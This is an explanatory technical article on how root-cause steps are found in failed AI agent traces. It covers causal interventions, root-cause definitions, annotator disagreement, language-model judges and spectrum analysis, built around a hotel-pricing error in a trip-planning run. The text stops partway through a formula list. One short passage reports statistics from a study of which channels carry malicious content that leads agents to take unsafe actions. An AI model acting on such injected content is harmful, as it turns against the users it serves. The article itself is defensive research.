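# Causal and correlation-based methods for finding root causes in AI agent traces

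## Agent traces, failures and what it means for a step to cause one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a terminal, reads the result and picks its next action, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Many systems put several agents on one task and have them pass messages to each other. When a run fails, the developer usually has a log of it and wants to know what to fix. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Some methods look for patterns in logs or have a second language model read a log and identify the responsible agent and step. Others try to establish cause and effect, either by tracing which steps depended on which or by changing a step and running the agent again. These causal methods generally cost more to run, and the main open question about them is how much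 they improve the results.

A *trace* is the full recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results from an agent's run on one task. Each entry is a *step*. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 traces of failed runs and stores each step as a number, a name, a role and the content. The division into steps is partly a recording convention, since one model reply with five tool calls can become five steps.

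### A hotel price that went wrong at step 74

One of those traces has 223 steps. In it, a team of agents running on the model Kimi-K2.5 planned a three-day trip that a user had requested for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, on a budget of $1,200. At step 72 a search returned prices for several places to stay. Lodging prices are always per night in TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, but the search result didn't include the unit. The agent in charge of lodging then recorded the candidates with five tool calls in a single output, steps 73 to 77. Step 73 recorded one apartment at "$483 for 2 nights" and step 74 recorded another, Lefferts Garden, at "$317 for 2 nights", although both figures were the price of one night.

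The mistake then carried into later steps. Steps 78 and 79 confirmed that the notes were on the team's shared blackboard. At step 83 the lodging agent recommended Lefferts Garden and calculated that $172 of the budget would remain. With the true lodging total of $634, the result would have been minus $145. At step 86 the planner allocated the $172 to food and activities. A verifier approved the budget and later, after a change of transport, rechecked the lodging without noticing the mistake. Near the end the manager agent caught an arithmetic mistake in the food and activities money and corrected it from $357 to $257, but it left the $317 lodging figure unchanged. The final itinerary, at step 220, books Lefferts Garden for both nights and gives no price for it. Flights at $596 plus lodging at $634 come to $1,230, which is over budget even without food.

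The human annotators blamed the lodging agent and marked step 73 as the root cause, 149 steps before the end of the trace.

### Why the visible error comes late

Nothing in this run crashed. The wrong figure looked plausible, so later steps could use it, and the checks relied on it. A *symptom* is a faulty step that only carries forward or reveals an earlier error, and here steps 83, 86 and 220 are all symptoms. In coding work, the symptom is often easier to spot. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives the traceback and the failing test as examples, and contrasts them with the earlier wrong diagnosis or misread file that made them inevitable. The distinction matters for repair. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes an agent that called the same repair module repeatedly until it ran out of time. The fault was an earlier decision to send the task to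 that module, although the module itself looked broken.

Long gaps between an error and its symptom are common. In LongRCA Bench, a median of 48 steps follow the marked root cause, and more than 100 do in 28.4% of traces, though these counts include steps unrelated to the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 88 failed runs and found that the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, with a median distance from error to symptom of 67% of the run. The second figure is less informative because they place the symptom where the agents deliver the failing output or the run ends, so an early error gives a long gap almost by definition. A language model annotated the runs, and no human has yet checked the annotations for consistency.

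The same study found that 68 of 95 failed runs contained a message or observation that contradicted the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 34 runs, agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of those responses fully removed the wrong belief. The manager's correction of $357 to $257 fits this pattern well, because it was a real repair made in the wrong place.

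### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Did step 74 cause the trip to fail? There are three different things one might try to find out.

*Association* concerns which events tend to occur together. Given logs of a thousand planned trips, one could compare the failure rate of plans in which an agent wrote "for 2 nights" beside a price with the failure rate of the rest. An *intervention* sets or redraws one step and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. For example, one could write "$317 per night" at step 74, let the team carry on, and see what plan it produces. A *counterfactual* concerns the run that actually happened, in this case whether the failed trip would have succeeded if step 74 had been right.

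A *structural causal model* makes the difference exact. It gives each variable an equation in terms of its causes and a chance term. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats an agent run this way, as a chain of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. With the chance term written out, as in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the action at step k is

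aₖ = f(sₖ, uₖ)

where sₖ is everything the model has in front of it (its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the messages so far) and uₖ is the luck of the draw, since a language model given the same input twice may answer differently. The tool then returns a result, which becomes part of the next state.

An intervention is an operation on these equations, which researchers write with the word *do*. The expression do(a₇₄ = x) deletes the equation for step 74, puts the value x in its place, and recomputes everything downstream with the remaining equations as they were. In a team of agents this means, in the formulation of *MACIE* (2025), overriding one agent's decision while the other agents and the environment respond naturally. So there are two failure rates to keep apart:

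- P(failure | a₇₄ = x) is the failure rate among runs in which the agent happened to write x.
- P(failure | do(a₇₄ = x)) is the failure rate when somebody makes it write x.

Shah lists five interventions on a run: redraw a step's action from the unchanged model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the message history, or swap in a different model from some step onward. They test different possible causes. Forcing the right note at step 74 tests whether the agent's reading of the price caused the failure. Adding the words "per night" to the search result at step 72 tests whether the missing unit in the tool's result caused it.

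### Confounders and mediators

The two failure rates differ when there is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both a step and the outcome and so links them without one causing the other. Task difficulty is a common confounder. Suppose that a tight budget makes the team run more budget checks and also makes the plan more likely to fail. Extra checks would then be correlated with failure across many logs, and a method that counted co-occurrences would identify them as a cause, even though removing them would not make the plan less likely to fail.

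*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses an existing collection of 24,000 runs to examine which channel carries the malicious content that gets agents to take unsafe actions. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the benchmark's labelled task pairs. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of risky behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore can't show whether service responses are more or less dangerous than local files.

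A *mediator* is a step that passes on the effect of an earlier one. The note at step 74 was a line on a blackboard, and it affected the booking only because the recommendation at step 83 used it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect, just by changing what a later step chooses to do. Anyone who corrected step 74 but held the recommendation at step 83 fixed would get the same booking and might wrongly conclude that the note was harmless.

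Conversely, *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that annotators may consistently judge a step defective although it has no identifiable causal effect on the outcome. Step 73 may be such a step, because it misprices an apartment that nobody booked. If only step 73 is corrected and step 74 stays as recorded, Lefferts Garden still enters the plan at half its price. If the agent instead redecides everything after the corrected step, it may well read the next price correctly too, having just written "per night". That is a guess, because the log doesn't establish that step 74 depended on step 73. The annotators marked the first of five notes that shared one misreading. This is a reasonable convention for choosing the root cause, though conventions differ, and it doesn't measure the step's effect.

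The trip case has a second gap. The benchmark's evaluator failed the itinerary for violations of common sense and never ran the budget test. The later diagnosis showed that the itinerary did exceed the budget. A rerun with the right lodging price might have stayed within budget and still failed.

Settling such questions requires an *executed counterfactual*, the outcome observed when someone reruns the agent after an intervention. One rerun is seldom enough because the agent's choices involve chance, so Shah's method runs the agent forward many times and compares the spread of outcomes. A substitute that takes fewer resources is a *simulated counterfactual*, a model's prediction of what would have happened, with no rerun. *MACIE* simulates the other agents' responses in a learned causal model. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses both approaches. It re-executes the later steps when it has something to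 execute them with, such as a Python interpreter, and otherwise has a model predict the result.

### The Who&When dataset

Many papers on failure attribution test their methods on Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled from 184 failed logs. The tasks are real-world questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants, GAIA and AssistantBench. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent had built a team of agents to suit the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. (The trip planner used Magentic-One's group chat as well, with its own set of specialists.)

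| | Automatically built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from GAIA | 98 | 30 |
| Logs from AssistantBench | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 126 | 58 |
| Log length in steps | 5–10 | 5–130 |

Most of these logs are short. The median is 10 steps, against 145 in LongRCA Bench.

Each log comes with a label that identifies one responsible agent and one step, and gives a reason in plain language. The labels use an interventional definition, under which a step in a failed run is a *decisive error* if replacing its mistaken action with a correct one would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted accordingly. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the root cause.

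Although the definition is counterfactual, the labels are human estimates of what the counterfactual would show. Three experts made them by reading the logs, without replacing the step and rerunning the system. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they discussed the 15 to 30% of labels they were unsure of until they agreed. Under the guidelines, they were to choose the agent first and then a step by that agent, to prefer the most serious mistake when several agents had erred, and to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

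Wang and colleagues also found, using a plain text search, that the model provider's content filter cut off the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but it is much harder to say whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

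### Three meanings of "correlational"

Papers that argue for causal methods often call the alternative "correlational", and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

An *association-based method* ranks steps by how they co-occur with failure across runs, or by how unusual they look. The term fits best when the ranking is statistical. For example, the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique that compares repeated executions of a task and gives each action a suspicion score based on the runs in which it appears. Although this method involves rerunning the agent, it doesn't set any step to a chosen value, so the scores are still associations and confounders can distort them.

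Shah instead uses the word for asking a language model to judge a transcript. Such a *transcript judge* reads one finished trace and names the responsible step without rerunning anything. A single trace isn't enough to compute a correlation. The judge may reason causally, for example that the $317 at step 83 came from the note at step 74, and it may be right, but nothing tests its answer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* calls a label "a judgment about a text, made in hindsight". Since a transcript judge doesn't compute correlations, evidence that confounders mislead pattern-counting doesn't count against it, and its poor score on a benchmark isn't evidence about confounding.

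The broadest usage covers any causal claim that no rerun has tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp hold that labels assigned by reading a completed transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They ask for an executed counterfactual in each case, or an estimation method validated against a representative set of cases with executed counterfactuals. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that most attribution methods infer responsibility from observed traces, which can identify plausible causes without showing that changing them would alter the outcome.

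By that standard, even some methods called "causal" are correlational. Qi and colleagues classify AgentTrace as causal inference. It reconstructs a dependency graph from a log and follows it backward from the visible error. It may well find the right step, but it does so without a rerun. The human labels in Who&When and the label on step 73 were also assigned without a rerun.

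## Deciding which step counts as the root cause

The root-cause label on a failed trace depends on how the root cause is defined, whether a person or a model assigns the label. Benchmarks for failure attribution use several definitions, so different steps in the same run can count as the root cause. A method's *step accuracy* is the share of failed traces in which it names exactly the labelled step, so it measures agreement with one definition as applied by one group of annotators.

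### Four definitions

Who&When's definition of a decisive error has a compact formal version. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run that results from correcting a mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The root cause is the decisive error with the smallest t.

It is unclear how the later steps should change after a correction. Zhang and colleagues say they are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which literally means that every later step goes right. On that reading, the first mistake in a run is always decisive, even if the agent fixed it two steps later, because correcting it leaves a run with no mistakes. The phrase could also mean that the agent continues as it really would, chance included. A correction then makes the run succeed only with some probability, and the definition doesn't say how high that probability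 must be for the step to count as decisive.

The definition of root cause matters because most errors in a failed run are not responsible for the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, 50 of them critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. Another 22 were never repaired but did no harm. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision relied on that count.

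Who&When's annotation guideline starts from the agent with the most serious mistake, so it can also give a different answer from the formula. Suppose a search agent makes a small but decisive mistake at step 4, and a coding agent makes its only mistake, a more serious one, at step 9. The root cause is step 4 by the formula and step 9 by the guideline.

In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and has not been repaired by the end. They also give rules for borderline cases. When one agent passes an instruction to another, the instruction is the root cause if it already contains the error, and the recipient's step is the root cause if it departs from a sound instruction. A verifier's failure to notice an error is never the root cause when an earlier step introduced that error.

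LongRCA's rule works less well when a repair takes many steps. An agent might use most of its allowed steps undoing an early mistake and then run out before finishing the task. The rule doesn't count the repaired mistake as a root cause, although the run might have succeeded without it. Qi and colleagues therefore keep a repaired error as a candidate root cause if the repair took up more than half of the run.

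Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, treat verifiers the other way round. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed traces, and its root cause is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails

If an agent invents a fact at step t and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it at step t + 2, the run was still recoverable until the verifier's step, so that step is the root cause. Applied strictly, the formula would usually pick out a much later step. Because a language model samples its output, an agent could nearly always still notice the problem by chance until the system submits its answer. In practice, the annotators have to judge which agent was supposed to catch the error, and the formula is little help with that.

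Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, mark three points in each failed run instead of choosing a single step. In 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line, they marked the decisive error, the *lock-in* after which no successful recovery occurs, and the first observable sign that something is wrong. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to change into a repository's directory. The command failed silently, and the agent took the empty output for success. By step 6 it had committed itself to the wrong directory, where it built an entire website. The first error message came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there.

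The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first sign, among runs that had one, at about step 16. Within a run, the median gap between error and lock-in was only one step, and 39% of runs had no gap, so the difference between the medians doesn't mean that agents typically have five steps to recover. Lock-in also describes only the recorded run. Zhao and colleagues state that they didn't see a recovery, but don't know whether one was possible.

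### The hotel price under each definition

In the Fort Lauderdale trip, the lodging agent misread nightly prices as two-night totals at steps 73 to 77. Only the LongRCA entry in this table is a real label, and the others come from applying each definition to the recorded steps.

| Definition | Root cause in the trip run |
|---|---|
| Earliest correction that flips the outcome (Who&When) | Step 73 if the agent redoes the later notes correctly, step 74 if they otherwise stay as recorded, and possibly no step at all |
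| Earliest decisive error never repaired (LongRCA) | Step 73 |
| Failure becomes inevitable (TraceElephant) | A missed budget check after step 86, or the itinerary at step 220 on a strict reading |
| Three markers (*Failure as a Process*) | Error at 73 or 74, lock-in at roughly 83 to 86, no observable sign within the run |

The largest difference is over the verifier. It approved the budget and later rechecked the lodging, so it is a strong candidate for the root cause under TraceElephant's rule. However, the search result gave $317 without a unit, and a verifier that compared the note with that result would have found the same number in both. It is debatable whether catching the error was part of the verifier's job. If it wasn't, the verifier didn't miss an opportunity to catch it.

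Choosing the lock-in step is also a matter of judgment, because the commitment could have come at either the recommendation in step 83 or the planner's budget in step 86. Nobody tried to repair the price afterwards, so the log has no failed recovery attempt that would help show when the lock-in happened.

The entry "possibly no step at all" is there because the evaluator failed the itinerary on common sense, not on the budget, so correcting the price might not have made it pass.

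### Why there may be no single answer

Better wording would settle only some of these differences. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test suspected steps by rerunning the agent. They first reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs in which Magentic-One attempted a GAIA question, and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the system had made several separate attempts at the task within one run.

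One such run has four attempts in 93 steps. The web-browsing agent first tried to reach a page by scrolling, then through a calendar, and then by the same route as before. The third attempt led to a fourth, guessing the page's address from a pattern, during which a content filter blocked the model's reply and ended the run. The Who&When label is step 32, in the first attempt, where the agent didn't scroll to the bottom as instructed. This label is defensible if better scrolling would have found the page. But the system abandoned that attempt and had other chances, each of which failed for a different reason. Correcting the calendar attempt might have saved the run just as well. When several corrections would each work, choosing the earliest breaks the tie but doesn't necessarily identify the most important one.

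In five of the 14 cases, Ma and colleagues could not separate a bad instruction from its bad execution. In the second attempt in the same run, for example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control for choosing the year, but the control didn't exist. The browsing agent could have reported this, but it clicked on something unrelated. LongRCA's rule for instructions covers faithful execution of a bad instruction and unfaithful execution of a good one, but not this case, where the instruction was bad and the agent didn't follow it.

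A third difficulty is *overdetermination*, in which two errors are each enough to produce the failure. The trip may be a case of it. Suppose that the violations of common sense and the misread price had unrelated origins. Write V = 1 if the plan violates common sense, B = 1 if the misread price puts it over budget, and F = 1 if it fails. A plan has to pass both tests, so

F = 1 if B = 1 or V = 1

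In the actual run, B and V are both 1. If someone corrects only the price, the plan still fails because of V, and if they correct only the other problem, it still fails because of B. Neither error is decisive by Who&When's formula, so there is no earliest decisive error to choose.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of *actual causation*, published in 2005, handles such cases. It still requires a cause to make a difference to the outcome, but allows other variables to be held at chosen values when testing for that difference. If V is held at 0, as if the plan had respected common sense, changing B from 1 to 0 changes F from 1 to 0. The account also requires that changing V alone not prevent the failure, and the plan does still fail when V is 0 and B is 1. The misread price is therefore a cause, and by the same argument with B and V exchanged, so is the violation of common sense.

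Halpern revised the definition in 2015 to allow holding other variables fixed only at their actual values. V must then stay at 1, so changing B alone makes no difference. The cause is now the two errors together, because changing both saves the plan but changing only one doesn't. The revised definition seems more useful for debugging because it identifies a set of repairs that together would have been enough. Testing one error at a time would miss both.

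The revised definition also helps when one mistake prevents another. Suppose an agent ruins its run with a bad command at step 20, but would otherwise have misread a file at step 40 and failed anyway. Correcting step 20 doesn't save the run, so the bad command isn't decisive in Who&When's sense. The revised definition lets us hold the misreading at its actual value, "did not happen". Correcting step 20 then changes the outcome, so the bad command is the cause, as most people would say. A developer would still have to fix both faults for the run to succeed.

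### How far people disagree

In seven of their 14 uncertain cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. (The three reasons for uncertainty overlap, so the counts add up to more than 14.) In one of these runs, the labelled step is step 4, where they saw nothing obviously wrong, and a content filter ended the run at step 24. In another, step 32 is labelled because the agent didn't find some information there, but step 20 could equally be labelled for the same reason.

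They then compared the step accuracy of two transcript judges on the uncertain labels and the rest:

| Judge | 14 uncertain labels | 15 other labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses the difference, but the figures agree with the paper's argument. The groups are tiny, and the 7% is one case out of 14. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of bad labels, since runs with several attempts are probably harder to diagnose anyway. Still, a judge that gets half of the clear cases right and almost none of the unclear ones has a different problem from one that is equally poor on both.

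Some of the uncertainty arises because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the logs.

LongRCA Bench measured agreement between annotators on a larger scale, before they had discussed their labels. Its annotators, 22 graduate students in computer science, labelled 294 of the traces more than once, which gives 310 pairs of labels. The labels matched on the responsible role in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%.

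When two annotators chose different steps, the steps were usually far apart. Only 31 of the 185 pairs that differed were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% of all pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators who blamed the same role chose the same step 59.0% of the time. When they blamed different roles, the median distance between their steps was 42, which suggests that they had different explanations of the failure rather than slightly different locations for the same one. Two experts later resolved the disagreements, so the released labels should be more consistent than the original ones. Still, a method that matched one annotator's label 40% of the time would do about as well as another annotator.

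Disagreement of this size doesn't necessarily make comparisons between methods unreliable. Zhang and colleagues rescored six methods on the 294 traces 10,000 times, each time picking one annotator's label at random for each trace. The same method had the highest exact step accuracy every time.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) favors keeping experts' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three paid experts independently reviewed 289 logs, marked every step they considered responsible for the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to different ideas of a correct strategy. For example, one expert may expect the system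 to search the web first and consider an early attempt at writing code the mistake, while another accepts the code and blames a later step.

The benchmark paper concludes that several attributions can be valid at once, and it ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them, to prioritize repairs. Considerable disagreement was inevitable, because the experts could mark any number of steps and weren't told which strategy to assume. The ranking can also misdirect repairs, because agreement among experts shows only that a step looks wrong. An obvious symptom might well get three votes while the less noticeable error that caused it gets one.

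Other annotators have agreed much more closely. Qi and colleagues had three people mark the earliest decisive error in each of 486 failed runs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 for 400 runs in which an agent used tools and talked to a user, and 0.67 for 86 much longer coding runs. Zhao and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94 on a similar measure across their labels, but their two annotators both started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement. For TraceElephant, agreement on the step was 0.64 on a comparable scale.

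These figures are not directly comparable with LongRCA's 40.3%, but correcting for chance can't explain most of the difference, because two people would rarely choose the same step in a long trace by chance. The kind of task is a more likely explanation. With a single agent, annotators don't have to decide which agent to blame, and explicit instructions leave them less room to disagree about the right strategy. The idea that failures have no single root cause is therefore well supported for teams of agents on open-ended tasks, but much less so for one agent following clear rules.

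### The origin, the last chance or the cheapest fix

A developer who wants to repair a system can choose a definition based on what the diagnosis is for, without deciding which definition is correct. Looking for the origin makes sense when the same mistake is likely to recur. In the trip, the origin is the lodging agent's tendency to treat a price without a unit as the total for the stay. Changing its instructions would deal with all five notes and help with other trips.

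The last chance to recover is a better target when the original mistakes are varied and hard to prevent. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the agent responded to one before lock-in in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures. Easier tasks may explain part of this association, but it suggests that improving an agent's response to warnings could help more than removing individual mistakes. However, it is hard to detect failing runs in time. A separate model that read the beginnings of runs to judge whether they were already lost flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

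The easiest fix may be at a step that isn't faulty. Adding the missing "per night" to the search result at step 72 would be a small change and might have prevented the misreading. But step 72 isn't the root cause under any of the four definitions as their annotators would normally apply them, because the tool returned what its designers intended and no agent had yet made a mistake. A method that selected step 72 would get no credit on Who&When or LongRCA Bench.

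## Ranking suspect steps by reading logs and counting patterns

A developer with a 223-step log can narrow the search for the faulty step without any model of cause and effect. The simplest way is to give the log to a language model and ask which step went wrong. Other methods run the task many more times and count which actions appear in the failures, or train a model on successful runs and look for steps that don't resemble them. All of these methods produce only a list of suspects, because none of them corrects a step to see whether the run then succeeds.

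### Three ways to show a log to a judge

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When and tested three transcript judges on it. The judges differ in how much of the log each model call includes and in the question in the prompt.

| Judge | What each call contains | What it returns | Average tokens per Magentic-One log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | The task and the whole log | An agent, a step number and a reason | 17,106 |
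| Step-by-step | The task and the log up to the current step | Yes or no on whether the newest step contains an error, with a reason | 87,720 |
| Binary search | The task and the segment still under suspicion | "Upper half" or "lower half" | 34,659 |

Each prompt also has a version that includes the correct answer to the task. Benchmarks provide that answer, but people debugging a deployed agent usually don't have it.

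The all-at-once judge's prompt requires it to blame one agent, even if none made an obvious mistake. The human annotators had to do the same.

The step-by-step judge stops at the first "yes", so a single false alarm ends the search, and its prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical. The judge also isn't given the later steps, so it can't take into account whether the agent repairs the error. This is a serious limitation because agents repaired more than half of the errors that Qi and colleagues found.

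The binary search judge gives the model the whole remaining segment and has it choose the half that contains the most critical mistake. (The paper's pseudocode differs from its prompt. In the pseudocode, the model sees only the first half and decides whether the error is there.) The search never returns to a discarded half, so it can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 130 steps takes eight choices, and if each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all eight would be right only 43% of the time.

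The costs follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a log has n steps of T tokens each, and ignore the instructions. All-at-once reads nT tokens. Binary search reads nT, then half of that, then a quarter, which comes to about 2nT, and the measured averages do differ by a factor of two. Step-by-step reads the beginning of the log over and over. If it stops at step i, it has read

T × i(i + 1)/2

tokens. On the Fort Lauderdale trip, all-at-once would read 223 steps' worth of text and binary search about 446. Step-by-step would read about 2,700 if it stopped at step 73, the labelled root cause and the first of the five mispriced notes. (The note on Lefferts Garden, the apartment that the team booked, is step 74.) The judge might well not stop at step 73, because the search result behind the note gave the price without a unit.

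All three judges need only one log and don't require rerunning the agent, so they are a sensible first pass when there are many failures and little time for people to review them. *ReCast* (2026) took this approach with 1,496 failed runs, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as all-at-once judges to name each run's root-cause step. Their valid answers were unanimous for 766 runs, and two of the three agreed for another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

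Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may share biases. One such bias is towards naming the step where the error becomes visible. In *AgentTrace* (2026), the prompt gave a judge the step where the system had failed and asked for the earliest cause, but the judge named the failing step in 82 of its 173 wrong answers.

### Panels and checkers

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* by Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac presents ECHO, a method that shortens steps far from the one under examination to make long logs manageable. ECHO keeps the two neighboring steps in full. It reduces steps two or three places away to a key decision of at most 50 words, steps four to six places away to a 20-word summary, and everything else to a "milestone" of at most 15 words. To shorten a step, it uses fixed text patterns to extract what follows phrases such as "Therefore" or "I conclude", and if nothing matches,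 it takes the step's first sentence.

This shortening uses no model calls, but it seems badly suited to finding an error like the wrong hotel price. In the shortened log leading up to the itinerary at step 220, the note at step 74 would be one 15-word extract among about two hundred. Some of the patterns also look for words like "failed" or "unable", which don't accompany a plausible wrong number.

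ECHO then has three analysts examine the run. They are calls to the same model with different instructions, drawn at random from six roles. One role demands strong evidence before blaming anyone, for example, and another questions even the reference answer. Each analyst returns a structured record with

- a likelihood of error between 0 and 1 for the agents it evaluated, with evidence
- a main conclusion that gives the responsible agent, the step and a confidence
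- alternative explanations.

The final version of ECHO uses separate calls to identify the agent and the step. The vote drops conclusions with confidence below 0.3 and weights the others by confidence. If one analyst chose step 83 with confidence 0.9 and two chose step 74 with confidence 0.5 each, step 74 would win by 1.0 to 0.9. How useful the weights are depends on how accurately the model estimates its own reliability.

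It is unclear how much the layered context contributes. The code in the paper's appendix gives the analysts the full text of every step and adds a sample of the layered context, cut off at 1,000 characters. If the experiments used that code, the analysts and the vote probably account for most of the method's accuracy. Analyzing a Magentic-One log took about 54,000 tokens, or $0.15 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doubling the panel to six analysts raised the token count to about 88,000 without improving accuracy.

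*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses several language models to check the argument of another, the judge. The judge receives the whole log and the criticism from any earlier rounds. It returns an agent, a step and three justifications: that the step is a mistake, that it is the first mistake related to the wrong outcome, and that later agents didn't or couldn't correct it. Three evaluators, also language models, each use the log and the judge's proposal to check one justification. Each returns a score from 0 to 100 for how sound the argument is, with a reason. A fourth check uses simple rules to confirm that the proposed step matches the log.

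The search ends when the four scores add up to more than 350. The three models can give at most 300 points, so a proposal that fails the rule check can't pass. If the total is too low, the judge reads the criticism and tries again. When the rounds run out, the method selects the proposal with the highest total.

RAFFLES looks for a decisive error in roughly Who&When's sense, but its evaluators can't rerun the agent, so they check whether anyone corrected the mistake. An uncorrected mistake can be harmless, though, and a coherent argument for the wrong step can score highly. In about 21% of the short Who&When logs and 17% of the long ones, a wrong answer survived every round, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to overconfident evaluators. On long logs, the judge at first tended to choose one of the first five steps, but the evaluators' criticism moved its choices closer to the true distribution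 in later rounds.

Two rounds take eight model calls. With Claude Sonnet 4, Zhu and colleagues report a cost of about $0.12 for a nine-step log and $0.31 for a log of about fifty steps. With the evaluators running in parallel, the wait averaged 16 seconds for the shorter log and 29 seconds for the longer one. At these prices, a developer could use a panel or a checker on every failure, but the extra calls are easiest to justify when someone is about to act on the answer. One call per log may be enough to sort a large backlog.

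### Counting actions across repeated runs

A judge that reads only one failed log can't tell whether a suspicious action also occurs in successful runs. Spectrum analysis compares failed runs with successful ones. Software engineers use it to find bugs by running a set of tests, recording which parts of the program each test executes, and ranking the parts by how strongly their execution correlates with failure. According to *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026), most classical fault localization methods work this way, and many automatic repair systems include spectrum analysis.

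For an agent, the equivalent of a test is one run of the task, and the equivalent of a piece of code is an action. Let n_cf be the number of failed runs that contain the action, n_uf the number of failed runs without it, and n_cs the number of successful runs that contain it. A common measure of suspicion is the Ochiai score:

Ochiai = n_cf / √[(n_cf + n_uf) × (n_cf + n_cs)]

This is the geometric mean of the share of failed runs that contain the action and the failure rate among runs that contain it. The mean equals 1 only if the action occurs in every failed run and in no successful run.

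Suppose the trip planner attempts the Fort Lauderdale task ten times, with 7 failures and 3 successes. The note "for 2 nights" appears in 6 of the failures and in 1 success, where the plan happened to have money to spare. The note scores 6/√(7 × 7) = 0.86. In all 7 failures and none of the successes, the manager ends with an apology for an incomplete plan. The apology scores 7/√(7 × 7) = 1.0 and ranks first, although it is only a symptom and removing it would not prevent any of the failures.

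The table adds two more actions and two other formulas. Kulczynski2 takes the ordinary average of the same two shares. Tarantula divides the share of failures that contain the action by the sum of that share and the share of successes that contain it.

| Action | Failures (of 7) | Successes (of 3) | Ochiai | Kulczynski2 | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note "for 2 nights" | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
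| Closing apology | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opening plan | 7 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rare tool timeout | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Ochiai rates an opening plan that appears in every run almost as suspicious as the real mistake. Tarantula separates the two more clearly but gives the maximum score to a timeout that occurred in only two failures. All three formulas rank the apology first or tied for first.

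*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, which adapts spectrum analysis to teams of agents. FAMAS reruns the failed task another 20 times from the beginning without changing anything. It then has to decide when steps in different runs count as the same action, a problem that barely arises with program code. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, converts each log, chunk by chunk, into triples of agent, action and resulting state, then groups triples that mean the same thing. If it groups "recorded a two-night price" with "recorded a nightly price", no formula can separate the mistake from the correct action.

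FAMAS ranks the groups with this score:

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

- K is the Kulczynski2 score with a discount for repetition. A run that contains the action f times adds λ^(f−1) to the count instead of 1, with λ = 0.9.
- α = 1 + log_{1/λ}(f₀), where f₀ is how often the action occurs in the failed run under diagnosis.
- β is the action's share of everything that its agent did across all the runs.
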